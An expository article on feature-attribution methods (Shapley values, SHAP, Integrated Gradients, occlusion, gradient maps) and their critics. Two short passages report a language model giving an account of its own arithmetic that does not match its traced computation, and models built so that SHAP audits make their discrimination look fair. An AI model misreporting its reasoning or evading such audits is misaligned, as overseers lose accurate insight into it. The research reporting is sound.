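# Feature attribution as an explanation of model predictions, its critics, and free-text rationales

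## What a feature attribution claims

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method assigns each part of the input, called a feature, a number for its share in the model's output. Features can be words in a text, pixels in a photograph or columns in a table of loan applications. Developers use the numbers to find faults in a model, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. People affected by a decision may want them to learn why it was made. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, appeared in 2016 and 2017. SHAP builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Language models now offer an alternative, since they can write reasons for their own answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers still dispute whether either kind of explanation gives a true account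 of the model.

### A function, a baseline and a list of scores

Feature attribution treats a model as a function that takes an input and returns a number, and some methods need no information about the model's internal workings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the input as x = (x₁, …, x_d), where d is the number of features, and the output as f(x). A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative computes a probability for each class, so the analyst first picks a class, say "positive", and f(x) is the model's score for that class. An attribution for this prediction is a list of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, one per feature. A number above zero means that the feature raised the score, and a number below zero means that the feature lowered it.

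Feature attribution explains a model after training, so the literature calls it post hoc. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts such methods with models designed to be readable from the start. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it can neither reduce the model's accuracy nor correct its mistakes. Those mistakes also need explaining. For one of the paper's sample reviews, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", the model gives the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.91. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18, so it misclassifies the review. Something in those five words produced the error (perhaps "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling"), and an attribution method should find it.

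"Share" and "contribution" are comparative words, though, and the comparison needs a second input. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, makes the point that importance only means something relative to what is "missing". The stand-in for what is missing is the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper behind Integrated Gradients, proposes a black picture for image models and, for text models, an embedding of zeros (an embedding is the row of numbers that represents a word inside the model). Sarpong and Commey list other choices, among them the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the picture. With a baseline x′ in hand, many methods impose a condition called completeness:

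φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. If the comedy review gets 0.91 and a blank review gets 0.5, the word scores must add up to 0.41. A different baseline can change that total, and possibly the ranking of the words. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

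Choosing which output to explain takes care when a model writes text, because the model computes each word from both the prompt and the words it has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" that covers the prompt and the earlier French words puts most of the weight on "Le chien est", while one that covers only the prompt puts it on "black". Both can be correct, as answers to different questions. When Nguyen ran one model on 120 questions from a public dataset, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question 25 per cent. Such a result does not show that the prompt hardly mattered. A classifier avoids this difficulty because it has a single output.

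### Description and justification

An attribution describes what the model used to produce its output, but does not justify that output as correct. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

A feature attribution can describe what influenced a prediction without justifying it. The difference is clearest when the attribution shows that the model relied on something it shouldn't have. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a chart of scores for "Mr. Z", a man for whom a model predicted a future arrest. The tallest bar is for his race. The chart is useful because it exposes discrimination, but nobody would accept it as a reason to expect the arrest.

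Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They note that Carmona and colleagues (2015) and Biecek (2018) had used "descriptive" for roughly this quality, and that Murdoch and colleagues had used "descriptive accuracy". Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models", and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which concerns how well the model fits the world. Errors can therefore arise both in what the model has learned about the world and in how the explanation describes the model.

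One of their cases has only the first error. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This finding described the model accurately, since the model was simple enough for people to examine directly. But the model had the effect of asthma backwards. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them aggressively, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have ranked them lower.

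Designers of explanations have gone back and forth between showing how a system reached its conclusion and justifying that conclusion. Early expert systems, programs that ran on hand-written rules, explained a conclusion by printing the rules behind it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that this proved inadequate and that designers began to supply justifications. Researchers argued that systems with justifications were better adopted, according to the review, which also warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

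In law, the worry is instead that an attribution may explain a result without justifying it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) places technical explanation in the "context of discovery", meaning how a result came about, and argues that the rights of consumers assessed by a credit-scoring model also call for a justification. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly holds that LIME or SHAP may help someone understand which inputs moved a result, but that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. Suppose a bank shows an applicant the attribution score for her postcode. If the method works, she has learned something true about the model, but the bank still has not said whether postcodes should count.

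### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg call the accuracy of an explanation "faithfulness" and its power to convince "plausibility". Neither guarantees the other, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) show with two extreme cases in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. A list of the features that the audience would use to make the prediction themselves would seem entirely plausible to them, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

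Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of photographs. They drew heatmaps, which show each pixel's score as a colour. For a picture of a horse, the heatmap of the first classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The heatmap of the second, an older type of classifier, highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source.

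The attribution was right about the classifier, even though relying on a tag is an absurd way to recognise a horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the second classifier's decision weakened markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the second classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

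*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the opposite combination. Researchers gave the language model Claude the sum 36 + 59 and traced part of its computation. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A teacher would accept that explanation, but the paths the researchers found work quite differently. The tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it does not strictly rule out some carrying elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

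The model's account of its sum is a self-explanation, an explanation that a language model writes about its own answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations as highly plausible and "questionably faithful". They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

When an attribution looks implausible, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault. Lyu and colleagues imagine an attribution for a sentiment model that puts the weight on "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The model may really rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data, or it may use "awesome", as it should, and the attribution method may have failed. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right; Lapuschkin and colleagues resolved the question in their case by editing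 photographs. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the measurement of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task.

An explanation has utility if it helps a person reach a goal, such as making a better decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as a separate quality. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Their imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions with the system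 than without it, although every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

### One prediction explained three ways

Scores are one of several forms of explanation. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human-written explanations, gives the sentences "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and "A white race dog runs around his yard". The task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a model answers "contradiction".

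An attribution might give hypothetical scores of 0.40 to "track", 0.35 to "yard", 0.05 to "around" and almost zero to the remaining words. A highlight marks a subset of the input without scores, here perhaps "track" and "yard". A free-text rationale states the explanation in a sentence, such as the review's example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

The highlight is the easiest form to read but gives the least detail. It does not show how much each word mattered, and it can leave out evidence. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it", highlighting only the first phrase is enough to support the label "negative" but misses half the evidence. Scores show how much each word mattered, but single-word scores cannot express the connection between "track" and "yard", which belongs to the pair. Sun makes this criticism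 of single-word scores in fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because it also occurs in the evidence, and therefore describes methods that score pairs of words or phrases. The free-text rationale states the connection between "track" and "yard" directly, using a fact about yards that is not in the input.

But people wrote that sentence to justify the correct label. If a model generated the same words, they would describe its prediction only if the fact about yards had played some part in the computation, and it may not have. Lyu and colleagues report that models do decently on this kind of task when they receive only the second sentence, so a model could predict "contradiction" without comparing the two sentences.

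### Two words and four probabilities

Suppose a sentiment model receives the two-word review "not bad". An analyst can mask either word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, and record the model's probability of "positive" each time.

| Words visible | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 |

If the baseline is the input with both words masked, the full phrase raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and a complete attribution has to divide that +0.2 between the two words. But each word's effect depends on whether the other is present. Adding "bad" on its own lowers the probability by 0.4, while adding it next to "not" raises it by 0.3. Adding "not" on its own lowers the probability by 0.1, while adding it next to "bad" raises it by 0.6.

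A highlight would mark both words without settling what each contributed. A free-text rationale might explain that "not" reverses "bad", making the phrase mild praise. That explanation is right about English and fits the four numbers, but anyone could have written it without seeing the model. The table contains everything an analyst can learn about the model by masking words, and no row gives the contribution of "bad".

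One school holds that the 0.2 can be divided exactly and fairly, and that the division follows from a few conditions any division ought to meet. Another measures how the output responds when parts of the input change, without requiring the measurements to sum to the 0.2. A third judges explanations by testing whether they help people predict the model's behaviour or catch its errors. Advocates of free-text rationales value them because a sentence can express things that a list of scores cannot, such as how "not" reverses "bad" in "not bad". Sceptics doubt that attributions reliably describe the model.

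## The case for dividing a prediction among its inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a reason not to rely on tests when choosing how to divide the 0.2 between "not" and "bad". An odd result may come from the attribution method or from the model. A test that deletes an image's highest-scoring pixels adds a third possible cause, because the damaged image may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The researchers could not think of a test that separated these causes, so they first wrote down the properties, called axioms, that any acceptable division must have, and then looked for a method that has them all.

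### Four conditions and one formula

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule that solves a problem of this kind in game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The value function v gives the profit v(S) when the group S comes to work, and the problem is to turn this function into one payment per employee.

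Shapley's rule meets four conditions. Under efficiency, which is game theorists' name for completeness, the payments add up to the profit of the full staff minus whatever the company earns with no staff. Under symmetry, two employees who would add the same amount to every group receive the same pay. Under the dummy condition, an employee who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Under additivity, if a company has two lines of business, an employee's pay for the whole equals her pay for one line plus her pay for the other.

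Only one division meets all four conditions, and "not bad" shows why. Separately, "not" changes the probability by −0.1 and "bad" changes it by −0.4, but together they change it by +0.2, which is 0.7 more than the sum of their separate effects. The game is therefore the sum of three simpler games, and additivity allows the analyst to divide each one separately. In the first, only "not" matters, so "bad" is a dummy and "not" gets the whole −0.1. In the second, only "bad" matters, so it gets the whole −0.4. The third has a value of 0.7 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The two words are interchangeable in this game, so each gets 0.35. The totals are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad".

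The same argument works for any number of features, and it leads to the Shapley formula:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all d features, and S runs over every group that lacks feature i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds when it joins S. The Shapley value of i is thus what i adds when the features are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order (only two orders if the features are two words).

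φ("not") = ½[(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.1)] = 0.25

φ("bad") = ½[(0.1 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.4)] = −0.05

The scores sum to 0.2, as they should. But a reader who saw only the −0.05 would not guess that "bad" has two large, opposite effects that nearly cancel.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, regard additivity as the weak point. They cite a game theory textbook that describes it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy). Without additivity, an analyst could give each word 0.1 and still meet every other requirement. But Kumar and colleagues also give a good argument for it. In a linear model with independent features, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d, the Shapley value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from its average μᵢ. Hardly anyone would want a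 different answer there, but an equal split would give the same score to every feature that has any effect, whatever its coefficient.

Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets the same share of the output, even when one of them is 10 and another is 0.1. A defender can reply that equal shares are correct, because the expected output is zero whenever any feature is unknown. But equal shares still don't show which feature was unusually large.

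### SHAP

Several researchers had already applied Shapley values to models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. What they added was an argument about the competing methods. Six of these, including LIME, explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_dz_d

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output with no features present. Methods of this form differ only in how they choose the scores. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that the scores should have. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness gives a score of zero to a feature that the input lacks. Consistency requires that if engineers change a model so that "not" adds at least as much to the output as before in every context, the score for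 "not" does not fall. According to their theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method of this form must sometimes break completeness or consistency.

The published theorem wrongly omits a symmetry condition, which Lundberg and Lee believed consistency made unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample using a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1. Suppose an analyst always adds the features in the same order and credits each with the change it makes to the output. If absent features count as 0, the product stays at 0 until the last feature is added, and that feature gets all the credit. This lopsided rule has all three properties. Van Batenburg's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), supplies the missing proofs, confirming that symmetry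 is necessary and that the theorem holds once it is restored. The error does little damage to the case for SHAP, since few people would object to symmetry.

### Exact values and estimates

The formula uses the value of every subset of features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. "Not bad" has four, a 20-word review has 1,048,576, and a 30-word review has more than a billion. Going through every subset is unnecessary for linear models, which have the simple expression above, and for decision trees, which have fast exact algorithms. For neural networks in general, the problem is #P-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

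Most users therefore estimate. The simplest way is to draw some orders at random and average over those. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP treats the task as a regression instead. It evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits the linear formula g to the results, weighting a subset of size s by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weights are largest for subsets that contain almost nothing or almost everything, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see. With these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients of the regression are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample they are an estimate, and usually a better one than random orders give for the same number of model evaluations. LIME fits a similar regression with weights its designers chose by judgement, which is why its scores need not be complete.

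Practitioners had noticed that estimates improve if they evaluate each sampled subset together with its complement, the subset of all the features left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. The score for "not" can be rearranged as

½[(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.1)] = 0.25

and now each difference compares a subset with its complement: both words with neither, and "not" alone with "bad" alone. Anything that a subset and its complement have in common cancels out. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of features and built an estimator, OddSHAP, that fits only the part that does not cancel. On a dataset with 101 features and about 11,000 model evaluations, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for a refined version of Kernel SHAP and 2.7 for random orders. It had the lowest error on all four test problems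 with 60 or more features. On each of the four smaller ones some other estimator did better.

An estimate alone does not guarantee how close it is to the exact value. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes limits between which the exact value must lie. Its algorithm sorts subsets into groups, such as those that include one feature and exclude another. It then uses techniques for proving facts about neural networks to find the most and the least that a feature could add to any subset in the group. If the gap is too wide, it splits the group and repeats. A standard program that goes through every subset ran out of memory beyond 20 features. The new algorithm found exact values for a network with 25 features in about five minutes, and took 13 seconds to get within 10 per cent of the output for one with 60. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not find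 tight limits. These were small networks for tables and handwritten digits, so the algorithm's main use for now is probably to check the estimators.

### Integrated Gradients

Pictures are harder still, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one random order takes 10,000 evaluations. But for a neural network we can also compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. In a linear model the gradient is the list of coefficients, so it seems natural to multiply each feature's value by its gradient and use the result as a score.

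This fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a model with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature's score is 0. But the output has risen from 0 at the baseline of x = 0 to 1, and no other feature could have caused the change. The paper rules out such results with an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

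Integrated Gradients repairs the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the example, the moving point is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the method is always complete as well as sensitive.

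In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and they can check the result by comparing the total of the scores with the change in the output. Completeness also makes the size of a score meaningful, which matters if the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of one molecule's score. In a related network from the same study, atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores, which revealed a gap in the network's design.

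Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Without it, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the scores might carry information about a network's architecture. Some methods that pass scores back through a network layer by layer break this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Deep SHAP, a fast approximation from Lundberg and Lee's paper, is one of them. An example is again the product of three features, each equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, Deep SHAP gives the features ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with x₂ and x₃, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼, although the product is the same. An attribution that satisfies the axiom can describe only the function a network computes,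 not the steps it uses to compute it.

Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives a different complete attribution, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, which average over many paths, each of which switches features from absent to present one at a time. The two methods can give very different attributions. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which limits it. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present.

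Sundararajan and Najmi trace the disagreement between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to one axiom for each method. Both methods satisfy dummy, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), symmetry and a condition about units of measurement. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's score not fall as the feature rises if raising the feature never lowers the output. Integrated Gradients is the only one that also satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Neither axiom seems clearly more reasonable.

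### What "absent" means

A model that expects ten numbers must receive ten, so a feature can't be left out the way an employee can stay at home. Somebody has to decide what replaces an absent feature before applying the Shapley formula to the model. The axioms don't help with this choice, because they apply only once the value function is defined.

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline x′, which supplies the values of absent features. Zero is a popular baseline, but sometimes a bad one. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes a person's gender. If the developers code men as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If they code men as 1 and adjust the model so that its predictions stay the same, his gender gets −10. Similarly, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius should leave the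 attributions unchanged, provided that the baseline is still the same temperature. Zero is a different temperature on each scale. An average baseline avoids the problem with gender codes, but compares the man with somebody half male and half female. With a black baseline for pictures, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

Many analysts therefore average over real data, in one of two ways. The marginal value function keeps the present features as they are and fills in the absent ones from people drawn at random from the whole dataset. The conditional value function draws only from people who share the present features. In symbols, with E for an average over the data:

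marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

If the features are independent, the two are equal. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example of how they differ when features are correlated, to which a story and numbers are added here. A lender's model approves everyone with a high income (output 1) and rejects everyone else (output 0). It also receives the applicant's postcode but ignores it. Half of all people have high incomes, half live in expensive postcodes, and 90 per cent have both or neither. One applicant has both.

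| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| income only | 1 | 1 |
| postcode only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| income and postcode | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. With the postcode fixed, the marginal value function still draws income from the whole population, half of whom have high incomes. The conditional one draws it only from people in expensive postcodes, 90 per cent of whom have high incomes. From the marginal column, the Shapley formula gives 0.5 to income and 0 to postcode. From the conditional column, it gives 0.3 to income and 0.2 to postcode. Both attributions are complete and satisfy all of Shapley's axioms for their own value function.

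Sundararajan and Najmi consider the 0.2 misleading. An auditor who saw it might conclude that the model used postcodes, when it did not. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method still gave those seven nonzero scores. The method also needs data that is often unavailable. If each of a person's values is unique in the dataset, all the features get equal scores whatever the model does.

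An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may still want that 0.2. A model can discriminate through a stand-in for a feature that its developers left out, and conditional values, unlike marginal values, can reveal the connection. But conditional values depend on which features the auditor lists. Suppose the lender's data contain a second column that repeats the postcode. Income's conditional score drops from 0.3 to about 0.23, and the two postcode columns together get about 0.27, even though every prediction stays the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could differ for this reason alone.

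Marginal values have a different weakness. They combine one person's values for the present features with another person's values for the absent ones, which can produce a combination that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column at random breaks that relationship, so the explanation depends on how the model handles inputs unlike its training data. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminated against real applicants but made unbiased predictions on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

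Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. To compute these values with Kernel SHAP, they assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional value function into the marginal one. So when the features are correlated, Kernel SHAP does not estimate the quantity that the paper defines.

### One answer to each question

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that these different versions of the Shapley value make the uniqueness result "meaningless", because people choose the method for axioms that are supposed to fix one answer, yet the versions give several. The objection is fair against anyone who presents a SHAP score as the contribution of a feature without saying which value function produced it. The theorem still holds, since it guarantees a unique division only once a value function has been chosen, and the same model allows more than one.

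*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) replies that the two value functions suit different purposes. A rejected applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so she needs the marginal version, which is "true to the model". A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model and wants to credit every gene that carries information about the response, so the conditional version, which is "true to the data", suits her better.

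They tested both cases. On data from a lending website, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with marginal scores. That result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature moves to its average. The second experiment, on genes, is more informative. The researchers used real measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal ones did. But marginal scores spread credit in a similar way when they were used with a different kind of regression, which spreads its weight over correlated genes.

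Sarpong and Commey take the same position about attribution methods in general. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified which axioms and which reference they want. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report these choices along with the scores. Their position answers the complaint that there are too many Shapley values, but it does not address the separate theorem that complete and linear methods can fail to predict how a model responds to changes.

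Reporting the baseline matters most when whoever chooses it has an interest in the result. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan with a baseline that has the applicant's age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things she can change. A bank could likewise choose a baseline with her postcode. The postcode would then score zero however heavily the model relied on it, and the attribution would still satisfy every axiom.

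## The case for measuring the model's response to changes

A rejected applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her can submit the same form with another postcode. If the decision changes, the postcode mattered. This test is simpler than the Shapley formula and requires no axioms. Several attribution methods likewise change the input and record what happens to the output. They differ in the size of the change and in how many features they change at once. Most of them do not divide the prediction into shares, so their scores need not add up to any particular total.

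### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion hides one part of the input and measures how far the model's score falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, so the classifier was using the dog. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active late-stage detector responded to the text on the car, but hiding the wheel affected the prediction most, so strong activity inside a network does not guarantee influence on its output.

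In the "not bad" example, the full phrase has a probability of 0.7. Masking "not" leaves 0.1 and masking "bad" leaves 0.4, so the occlusion scores are 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for "not" and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for "bad". They total 0.9, although the phrase raises the probability by only 0.2. Anyone who insists on completeness must therefore reject occlusion, but each score still measures how far the prediction would fall if that word were missing. The Shapley formula gives "bad" −0.05 because it also counts the effect of "bad" on its own. A defender of occlusion can fairly call that case irrelevant, since nobody wrote a review that said only "bad".

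Removing features one at a time fails when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose a review contains "superb" twice and either occurrence is enough for the model to predict "positive" confidently. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although hiding both would change the prediction. Occlusion also requires a choice of baseline, since something has to fill the gap. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that replace a word with a neutral value from methods that delete it. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which is a well-formed review with the opposite meaning.

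### Changing every feature slightly

Hiding every pixel of a picture in turn takes thousands of evaluations, while the gradient covers all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified its use by starting from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's coefficient shows how much the pixel matters. A network isn't linear, but close to a particular picture I₀ a linear formula approximates its class score S:

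S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A large entry in w means that a small change to that pixel strongly affects the score. In a colour picture each pixel has three values, and the map shows the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring signs.

Simonyan and colleagues checked these maps by using them to locate objects. Their network was trained on which object each picture showed, but not where it was. A simple procedure that started from the gradient map failed to locate the object in 46.4 per cent of the pictures in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on object positions.

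The gradient shows which feature would move the score most if it changed a little. When the output has levelled off, as in the one-feature model that motivated Integrated Gradients, the gradient is zero. This is correct, since moving x from 2 to 2.1 leaves the output at 1, but it doesn't mean that the feature played no part in getting the output there. Measuring the effect of a small change is also slightly strange for text, because nobody can change the word "bad" a little. An analyst can change its embedding a little, but the result is not the embedding of any word.

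Multiplying the gradient by the input scores each feature's contribution instead of the model's sensitivity to it. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to y. For other models, the product is what each feature would add if the linear approximation held all the way to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects for images. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with a black baseline. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none, so although these maps look sharper than plain gradients, part of the sharpness may be copied from the photograph.

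Plain gradient maps look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates over tiny distances. They took a picture, moved gradually to a second one that looked identical, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives swung strongly, although the network classified every picture on the way correctly. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the picture n times and averages the n gradient maps:

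M̂(x) = (1/n) × [ M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ) ]

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The resulting map now shows which pixels would change the score, on average, over pictures that look much like the original.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 pictures and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. But they judged coherence by eye, looking for highlights that fell on the object, which tests plausibility. They concede that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide pixels that matter. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that noise can push a pixel outside the valid range, for instance to a value brighter than white, so the average includes gradients for pictures that cannot exist.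 By the paper's calculation, this out-of-range sampling accounts for up to 12.6 per cent of a SmoothGrad map.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM measures sensitivity inside the network instead of at the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, whose layers consist of pattern detectors. Each detector k produces a grid of numbers Aᵏ that records how strongly its pattern occurs at each place in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last layer of detectors, because its patterns are the most like whole objects and it still keeps track of position. They first compute how sensitive the score y for a class is to each detector, averaging the gradient over the Z cells of the grid:

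α_k = (1/Z) × Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

They then add up the grids with these numbers as weights and set negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σ over k of α_k Aᵏ)

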